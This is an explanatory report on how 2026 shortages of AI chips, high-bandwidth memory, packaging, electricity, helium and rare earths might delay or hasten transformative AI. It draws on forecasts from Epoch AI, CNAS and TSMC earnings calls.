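# Whether Shortages of Chips, Power and Materials Delay or Hasten Transformative AI

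## What the question asks and how a shortage can move a date

Developers build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised chips, which need fast memory and a great deal of electricity. Producing the chips, memory and electricity takes raw materials, factories and money. Several of these inputs are scarce in 2026. Some AI forecasters expect the scarcity to delay the most consequential systems, while others expect it to have little effect or even to hasten them.

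Such systems are usually called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky, who was setting priorities for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also gave more concrete tests. An AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, or if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that sets off such a transition. The term is deliberately broader than "artificial general intelligence", a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, because AI might change the world through only a few fields. The research institute Epoch AI used nearly the same definition in a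 2023 forecasting model, but added that the change would come if people deployed the AI widely. That condition matters in a shortage because a lack of chips can delay the invention of such a system and can also leave too few chips to put a finished one to work.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or economic effect. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. Epoch AI's 2023 model had a median date of 2029 and a 10 percent chance of a date after 2084. It multiplies the money available for training an AI model by the computation each dollar buys, scales the result up for better algorithms, and compares it with an estimate of the computation transformative AI requires. Any timeline of this kind depends on a guess about supply, so a shortage that the guess didn't account for changes the date.

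### Compute and what developers use it for

Compute is the processing capacity available for AI. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, converted to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly seventeen times as many as two years earlier.

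Developers divide this capacity among training compute, which builds a model; experiment compute, which tests research ideas; and inference compute, which runs finished models for users. Epoch AI found that about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training together. Only a small part of the research half goes to final training runs, which produce the models that customers eventually see. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12 and 23 percent. The final run's share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments.

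Because of this split, a company short of chips can choose what to cut. It can serve fewer customers and lose revenue, shrink its next model, or run fewer experiments. Running fewer experiments may leave the next model on schedule but weaken later ones.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them. If a new training method needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a guess of 4.5, though both figures are rough.

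A shortage matters only when the scarce input is the binding constraint, meaning the one that limits output now. A data centre with power for 100,000 chips but only 60,000 chips on site is limited by chips, so a second power line would not help. Once more chips arrive, power may become the constraint. The constraint can also differ between one company and the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers. A developer with enough money can therefore still grow faster than world supply by taking a larger share of it. As that share rises, there is less left to take, and the chip industry's output eventually limits the developer's growth.

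### Later than what?

A shortage delays transformative AI if the technology arrives later than it would have with plentiful supplies. Today's expected date is the wrong baseline for measuring that delay, because forecasts change for many reasons at once. Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI in 2032, then chips run short while somebody finds a much better training method, and the forecast moves to 2030. The shortage may still have delayed it by a year, if the forecast would have been 2029 with plentiful chips.

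Nobody can observe when transformative AI would arrive without a shortage, so every estimate of a delay compares two runs of a model. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, use the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. If compute keeps growing as it did from 2018 to 2025, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2029. If compute instead follows OpenAI's spending forecast, which flattens from about 2028, they project 2033. This four-year delay is relative to the old trend, which is only one possible assumption about growth without a shortage. A company might slow its spending because it lacks revenue, even if chips are in full supply.

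The length of an interruption is also a poor guide to how far it moves the date. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculated that this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but suspected that the figure was slightly too low. The company's research continues in the meantime. The forecasting model behind this estimate gives a longer delay for a rule that looks milder. If Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new AI model in its own capability research, throughout the coming period of fast progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later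 and that of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Likewise, chips that arrive six weeks late may delay transformative AI by days or months, depending on what work has to wait for them.

### One loss, or slower growth

Two kinds of shortage have very different effects on when transformative AI arrives. In one, a fire, a blockade or an export ban can remove part of the supply once, after which growth resumes. In the other, growth settles at a lower rate.

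If compute multiplies by *g* each year, it takes ln *M* / ln *g* years to grow *M*-fold. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the stock of compute grows at that rate, losing half of it delays growth by the time needed to double it again, which is ln 2 / ln 2.5 years, or about nine months. If the stock stays intact but growth falls to 1.6-fold a year, a tenfold rise takes about five years instead of two and a half.

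| Compute needed, as a multiple of today's | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years if half the stock is lost once | Years at 1.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 14.7 |

The single loss delays the goal by nine months, however far off the goal is. The lasting slowdown in growth roughly doubles every wait in this example, so it causes a longer delay the further off the goal is. The two delays are equal when the goal requires about twice today's compute, and for larger goals the slowdown causes the longer delay.

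The delay is nine months if growth resumes at the same percentage rate from the smaller base, as it would if the shock had also halved the factories' output. If the factories still deliver what they would have without the shock, new chips soon far outnumber those lost, and a tenfold rise comes only about three weeks later.

The example leaves out software progress, which is a large omission. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of chip growth, a tenfold rise in *effective* compute takes about 13 months with fast chip growth and 16 months with slow, a delay of three months. But algorithms may improve only because researchers have ever more compute to test them on. If software progress slows in proportion to compute, the wait grows from 13 months to about 25. Much of the disagreement about shortages is about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

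### The rival claims

The simplest view is that less compute slows research, by an amount that depends on the returns to compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving compute growth halves capability growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how a developer divides its chips. In that model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the amount of research compute at a given moment, so a laboratory with a quarter of the chips still works at half the speed.

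The counterargument is that scarcity forces efficiency. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, attributed the technique of spreading one computation over many processors largely to the fear that single chips would stop improving. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues, however, that efficient methods come from experiments, which need chips, so companies with more chips can run more experiments.

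Some people also claim that delay stores up a later jump in progress, which people in the field call an overhang. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposed as the default explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and unused compute together.

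Scarcity may intensify competition between AI companies, since chips that one company secures are unavailable to its rivals, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It may instead reduce the number of competitors. The think tank CNAS (2024) expected rising training costs to leave a handful of firms at the frontier.

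Finally, delay may give safety work more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, has called for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 so that the world can prepare. But safety researchers also use chips. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), they get 5 percent of a laboratory's compute, and a shortage that reduces the total could leave them with less.

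### A slowdown foretold in 2022

The argument predates the present shortage. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI showed that the compute behind the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, more than elevenfold a year. Many people took this as a sign that very capable AI was close. Garfinkel argued the opposite in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, revised in 2019, because unexpectedly fast growth in compute meant that each unit had produced less progress than people thought, and growth that fast would soon run into limits.

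Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put dates on those limits in January 2022. They used the price Google charged for its own AI chips, about $450 for one petaFLOPS-day, which is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. At that price, the largest model on the trendline would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than the output of the United States economy by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chip supply was a similar limit. By the end of 2025, one model would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years, and if the estimate of supply were ten times too low, the limit would come just a year later. Lohn and Musser concluded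 that the trend would break within two or three years, "and certainly well before 2026". They thought growth would probably slow rather than stop, and that researchers would turn to better algorithms and narrower applications.

The trend did break, and compute for training leading language models has grown only about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), while the trend implied a cost of several billion dollars by then. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a size the trend would have passed in 2022.

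But fivefold growth a year is still fast, and whether growth slowed depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which draws on a wider set of models, found growth of four to five times a year from 2010 to May 2024, with no change in the trend at the time of the forecast. Lohn and Musser correctly calculated where an elevenfold trend would lead, but their forecast was a poor guide to how much compute developers would go on to use. Someone who had read it as a reason to expect little from larger models would have been wrong.

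Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* has since argued for a slowdown on different grounds. Lead time is the time between deciding to build capacity and first getting useful output from it. A company spending tens of millions of dollars on compute can get its chips in about half a year. One spending tens of billions has to wait two or three years for a very large data centre and its power plant, and may also need chip factories that do not yet exist.

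## Why chips and memory are scarce and how fast supply can grow

An AI chip combines parts from a handful of suppliers. Silicon dies do the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data, and a step called advanced packaging joins the two. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production has become the binding constraint on new AI computing capacity in 2026, whereas in the previous two years it was most often electricity for data centres.

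### From silicon wafer to finished chip

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. It builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into individual chips, called dies. Its manufacturing processes have names such as 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre, with lower numbers for newer processes that pack circuits more densely. Nvidia, Google and the other main designers of AI chips don't have their own advanced chip factories, so they book wafers at TSMC.

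HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each stack consists of layers of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary phones and computers. When a chip runs a finished model for users, its speed depends heavily on how quickly it can move data through this memory. HBM has also become the most expensive component. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM made up about half of component costs for the four main US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Their total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

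TSMC also does most of the packaging. Its method, called CoWoS, places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections into the space. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so an order takes around four months even if every supplier has spare capacity.

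Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's supply of each component the four designers used in 2025.

| Component | Suppliers | Share used by the four US designers, 2025 | When it was the main limit on chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3 to 5 nm) | Mostly TSMC | About 12% | Increasingly in 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | From 2025 |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | 2023, and late 2024 to early 2025 |

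Epoch AI's quarterly series gives a lower figure for packaging, about 80 to 85 percent, after TSMC expanded its lines during 2025. Both figures are approximate, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity and Epoch AI had to rely on industry estimates.

### How the bottleneck moved

In late 2024 and early 2025 the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, which TSMC was already expanding quickly. By the estimates Epoch AI used, capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, a nearly fivefold increase in two years. Packaging is also relatively cheap to expand. TSMC planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 investment budget on packaging, testing and a few smaller items combined, and 70 to 80 percent on advanced logic.

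As the packaging shortage eased, memory became the bottleneck. Chinese companies had been large buyers of HBM, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. New American export controls then closed off that market, which freed supply for the four US designers. But they were moving to chips with much more memory, and by the second half of 2025 they used almost everything the three makers produced, even though supply was growing. Micron estimated that the world HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

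Logic wafers were easier to get in those years because AI chips used few of them. They have become harder to get as designers move to the 3-nanometre process, which TSMC uses for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's seventh-generation TPU. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100 percent since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance. In November 2025 C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could produce.

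The reported easing in the packaging shortage didn't last. In May 2026 CNAS still cited an industry description of packaging as "tight but easing". Two months later, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing method, EMIB-T, that would meet some of the demand. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found packaging and both of TSMC's newest logic processes in short supply in the third quarter. With several parts this scarce, increasing the output of one soon leaves production limited by another.

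### Why new factories come late

Logic and memory factories both need clean rooms, which take years to build. Wei says a new TSMC factory takes two to three years, while CNAS estimates two to four and sometimes longer. TSMC says an entirely new process takes more than five years to go from the start of development to high-volume production. Wei said in January 2026, as quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, that the year's investment would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Output today therefore depends mostly on what a few companies chose to build several years ago.

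TSMC and the large memory makers chose to invest less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and spending on AI data centres rose steeply afterwards. The memory makers were losing money at the time. In the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, many customers had placed duplicate orders to be sure of supply, and manufacturers who expanded to fill those orders ended up with idle capacity.

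Demand for memory can jump within months, but a new factory takes years to build. When prices are high, every producer builds at once, the factories open together, and prices collapse. These cycles have reduced the number of significant producers from more than twenty in the 1990s to three main ones. Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines to equip them, but the remaining producers still have good reason to doubt that the boom will last.

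TSMC faces a similar risk, because nearly all of its costs come from building and equipping factories, and those costs remain if orders disappear. Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution is rational for TSMC but shifts the cost of underestimating demand to the cloud companies, who lose revenue when they can't get chips. In Stratechery's view, only a strong competitor, such as Samsung or Intel, would make TSMC build faster. But a customer needs years to get a chip working on another company's process, so competition is slow to develop too.

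Wei also has a reason to discount customers' forecasts. At the July earnings call, he said that each customer tells TSMC the truth about its plans, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." AI companies competing for the same users can each plan for success in good faith, but their plans can add up to more chips than the market will buy. TSMC therefore checks the construction of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. CNAS points out that chipmakers can also underestimate demand, because a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips than it will want once the power arrives.

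Two further problems limit the supply of memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so when a maker switches a line from DRAM to HBM, each gigabyte of HBM replaces three or four of DRAM, which AI data centres also need. Memory chips also hold little more data per unit of area than they did a decade ago. Makers used to raise output a great deal by shrinking their circuits, but now they need more factories for the same increase.

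Investment has recovered since 2025. TSMC raised its investment by 37 percent to $41 billion that year, planned $52–56 billion for 2026, and in July increased that to $60–64 billion. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company doesn't normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its planned size, but would now build three more 3-nanometre factories, in Tainan in Taiwan, in Arizona and in Japan. TSMC added a fourth, also in Tainan, in the October call, which 张 (2026) transcribes in Chinese in *台积电法说会*.

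TSMC expects the first Tainan factory to start volume production in the first half of 2027, the Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, the second Tainan factory in the first half of 2028 and the Japan factory in 2028. It also expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Until the factories open, it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and getting more wafers out of existing lines.

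### The room to outbid phone makers

For years AI companies could get more advanced chips without waiting for a new factory. Phones, personal computers and network equipment used most of TSMC's advanced wafers, and AI chip designers used about a tenth, so the designers could increase their share several-fold by outbidding other customers. The DRAM market was also large long before the AI boom, and buyers for AI data centres took more of the existing memory supply.

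Growth of this kind soon reaches a limit. Suppose AI chips use 12 percent of advanced wafers and their use doubles every year. If the total supply doesn't grow, AI chips will need all of it after about three years. TSMC says its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean account of the October call. If the supply of advanced wafers grew by 8 percent a year, AI chips would reach the limit less than five months later. The real date should be later than this because TSMC now plans to put most of its new capacity into advanced processes, but AI chips won't get the whole supply, because phone makers won't give up all their wafers.

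The shift is visible in TSMC's revenue, where the share from smartphone chips fell from 26 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 21 percent in the third, while the share from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 61 to 68 percent. However, CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with long records of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Wei says that the company doesn't favour particular customers.

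In memory, AI buyers have less room left to take supply from other customers. CNAS estimates that AI accounts for the majority of DRAM demand, so taking all the remaining supply would less than double what AI gets. Some of the other customers are leaving. In May, industry analysts expected higher memory prices to shrink the PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. Data centres can use the memory that would have gone into those devices, but this is a one-time gain.

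Long contracts further limit the supply available to newcomers, who often can't buy at any price because producers have sold their output years ahead. TSMC has sold its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, according to CNAS, and sold all the capacity of a planned fourth Arizona factory before starting to build it.

### How fast supply has grown

The world's supply of AI compute has still grown fast. In an October 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the latest quarter in Epoch AI's data, which ended in July.

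The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth is weak evidence that shortages have become worse. In 2023 companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT, and sales started from a small base. Packaging also limited supply that year, according to CNAS, yet compute still grew sixfold. Supply can grow quickly and still fall short of demand. For example, analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly for lack of packaging. Yet Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, some 65 percent more than in the second.

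The computing power of those shipments doubled, because the newer chips were also faster. Better designs get more computing out of each wafer, so compute can grow faster than wafer supply. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, spending has to grow only about 1.7-fold a year for new compute to grow 2.5-fold a year. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new sales.

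TSMC's revenue forecast allows a rough check on whether this pace can last. In January 2026 the company expected its revenue from AI chips to grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year for five years. If total spending on AI chips grew at the same rate, and performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, new compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year, only a little below the recent trend. In July Wei said the outlook had become stronger but declined to give a new number. The estimate leaves out memory, a serious omission when HBM is the largest component cost. If HBM makers can't keep up with demand, or if they raise prices enough, the same spending will buy less compute.

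Two other measures give higher growth rates and are easy to confuse with this one. The total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but that average includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks and depend heavily on memory speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting only arithmetic operations therefore understates how much more work the new chips can do for users, but training new models has not necessarily become easier to the same degree.

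### Prices, rationing and forecasts of the end

Computing normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, but renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more per hour in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Memory prices have risen much more. Over 2025, prices rose by more than 600 percent for some kinds of DRAM and by more than 300 percent for flash memory, which is used for long-term storage. Prices have kept rising since then. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports that this was the nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than double the price a year earlier.

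Suppliers use other means besides price to decide who gets chips. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Wei said in July that TSMC avoids sudden large price rises because they would ruin its customers, so it has to ration in other ways. Memory manufacturers short of supply have turned to long-term contracts (Han, 2026, *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts*). Meta is keeping some older data centres in service longer because it can't buy new servers fast enough, and the shortage has also led Anthropic to tighten limits on the use of Claude at busy hours.

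Suppliers' forecasts of when the shortage will end have not become more hopeful during 2026. In January, Wei hoped the gap would narrow in 2028 and 2029. CNAS reports that he said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, TSMC expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026 and said that factory equipment was also scarce. It raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44 percent but left its investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

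The head of SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could continue until 2030, and Micron's chief executive expects memory supply to fall well short of demand "for the foreseeable future". Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports a more recent forecast from the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory products but isn't one of the three big producers. This executive expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply and demand will balance before late 2028.

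All of these forecasters sell chips, and customers who expect scarcity are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. Their forecasts also assume that AI companies will keep buying. In October investors sold Asian chip shares on fears of slower AI development and costlier borrowing, though TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, says the present shortage could end in overcapacity, as earlier ones did. A fall in orders would end the shortage sooner than any new factory could, but AI compute would then grow more slowly because companies would be buying fewer chips.

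## Whether electricity, raw materials or money will bind next

If chips became plentiful, AI compute would grow faster only until something else ran short. Data centres need electricity to run the chips, and chip factories use gases and metals that a few countries control. The spending required is also approaching the cash that the largest cloud companies earn. A lack of power or money could slow growth for years, while a missing material is more likely to stop production suddenly.

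### A 2024 forecast that put power first

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of several limits would allow. It based its figures for future power and chip supplies on the plans of utilities and chipmakers and on outside projections. It assumed that one company could get 10 to 40 percent of the total supply and would train for two to nine months.

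| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
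| Unavoidable delays in the computation | Similar to 2024 hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that power would limit larger runs first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts if nothing improved, more than a tenth of all US generating capacity. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the remaining power need, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the requirement to about 6 gigawatts.

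US data centres could draw about 40 gigawatts in 2024. If that capacity grew 15 percent a year, it would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which ordinary internet and cloud services would use 60. If the best-supplied company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put four-fifths of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

That is only slightly more than the 6 gigawatts required, and the margin could easily disappear because AI gets only the power that other uses leave over. If total growth is 10 percent a year instead of 15, the same calculation gives 11 gigawatts for AI and less than 3 for the largest run. Cloud companies could respond by giving AI some of the power they had planned for other services.

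In a later paper, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute raised the likely requirement to between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Many training runs already last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to spend a year training a model with methods that are going out of date. The two organisations therefore expect runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year, so more of the growth has to come from larger clusters of chips. They also consider it plausible that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, including over 50 in the United States, up from about 5 there when the paper came out. These are projections of demand, and the paper doesn't model in detail whether utilities could supply that much.

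The 2024 study forecasts what is possible, and developers may not choose to go that far. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is about 400 times smaller than the study's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. To close that gap by the end of 2030, developers would have to multiply the size of their largest runs by about 4.5 each year. The required growth would be slower if somebody has already trained a much larger model without publishing its size.

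### Power is cheap but slow

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2024. Building enough gas-fired capacity to run one would cost $1,500 to $4,000, and generating the electricity would cost about $2,000 more. If developers paid for every power station themselves, their hardware bill would rise by only about 20 percent. That figure could reach 40 percent by 2030, because the price of chips is falling faster than their energy use for the same amount of computing. Developers would probably still pay for the power rather than leave chips idle.

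Getting the power on time is harder. In 2024 a new US power plant waited five years on average for a connection to the grid. A new transmission line took about ten years, and a large transformer, which changes the voltage so that a site can use the supply, took up to two. Power plants were often faster to build, and gas and solar plants took less than two years.

Getting power through the grid is slow, so companies try to avoid it by generating electricity on site or buying it from a plant next door. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of the grid's costs, and asked regulators to limit the supply to 300 megawatts. Existing plants have little uncommitted power to sell this way, and the most recent US plants above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build.

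Gas is the most likely source of a quick expansion in electricity supply. The United States added 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 gigawatts a year, which would be enough for the AI growth that Epoch AI projects. But new gas plants need pipelines as well as turbines, and the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, thought pipelines could be the obstacle.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, each with its own power supply, as Google DeepMind has already done. Epoch AI calculated that the delay in sending data between distant sites would not prevent a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and that companies could lay enough extra fibre at modest cost. A local power shortage therefore limits a large company less than a national shortage would.

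By 2026, according to CNAS, chips had replaced power as the main limit on new AI capacity. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, which was about the size of training runs in 2030. Utilities may still not have caught up, because power can stop being the main limit when chips arrive more slowly than data centres. If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, the electricity needed for each year's new chips will grow about 1.8-fold a year. TSMC's new factories, due to open from 2027, could therefore bring the power shortage back. In June 2026 Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, still named power as a bottleneck and added helium as one that people overlook (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

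### Why a cheap material can stop a factory

Suppose that making a $30,000 chip takes one dollar's worth of a gas that has no substitute. A thousandfold increase in the gas's price would raise the chip's price by about 3 percent. But if the gas runs out, the manufacturer loses the entire sale and still has to pay most of the cost of its factory. It will therefore pay almost any price for the gas that leaves a profit on the chip.

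When chipmakers can outbid other buyers for a scarce material, its price rises until less profitable users stop buying, and chipmakers can continue production even though total supply has fallen. Bidding works less well if chipmakers already use most of the supply, because they can then only outbid one another. It may also fail if a government refuses to license exports.

Helium was the clearest test in 2026. Chipmakers use it for cooling during production, including in the machines that print the finest circuits. The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of world supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor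 sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). In July China temporarily banned its own helium exports, and Hsiao saw this as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption (*China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026).

Helium has almost no substitute. Neon could do the cooling, but the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much. Factories can redesign equipment to use less helium, but that takes time. The US government can no longer draw on its helium reserve, which it sold in 2024.

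Helium buyers mostly found other suppliers. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas company, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent that month, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). That increase was modest for such a large loss of supply, although long contracts may have delayed part of the rise. The memory maker SK Hynix said early in the year that it had enough stock and several suppliers. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American manufacturer, said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries.

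### Rare earths, gallium and Chinese licences

China has a stronger hold on several metals than Qatar has on helium, and it decides who may buy them. A shortage of yttrium, a rare earth, would threaten chip production most directly. Etching machines use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to carve circuits into wafers. The plasma wears away the inside of the machine, and loose particles can ruin chips, so manufacturers coat some parts with yttrium compounds. The coatings that protect gas turbine blades from heat also need yttrium. A severe shortage could delay both chips and the power plants meant to run them.

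China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, a group that includes yttrium, and even ore from Myanmar usually goes to China for processing. Yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe in November 2026, about 125 times its price in China, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), a Chinese account that draws on Bloomberg and Reuters. Chinese exports to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan bought more elsewhere, but its total imports still fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tonnes.

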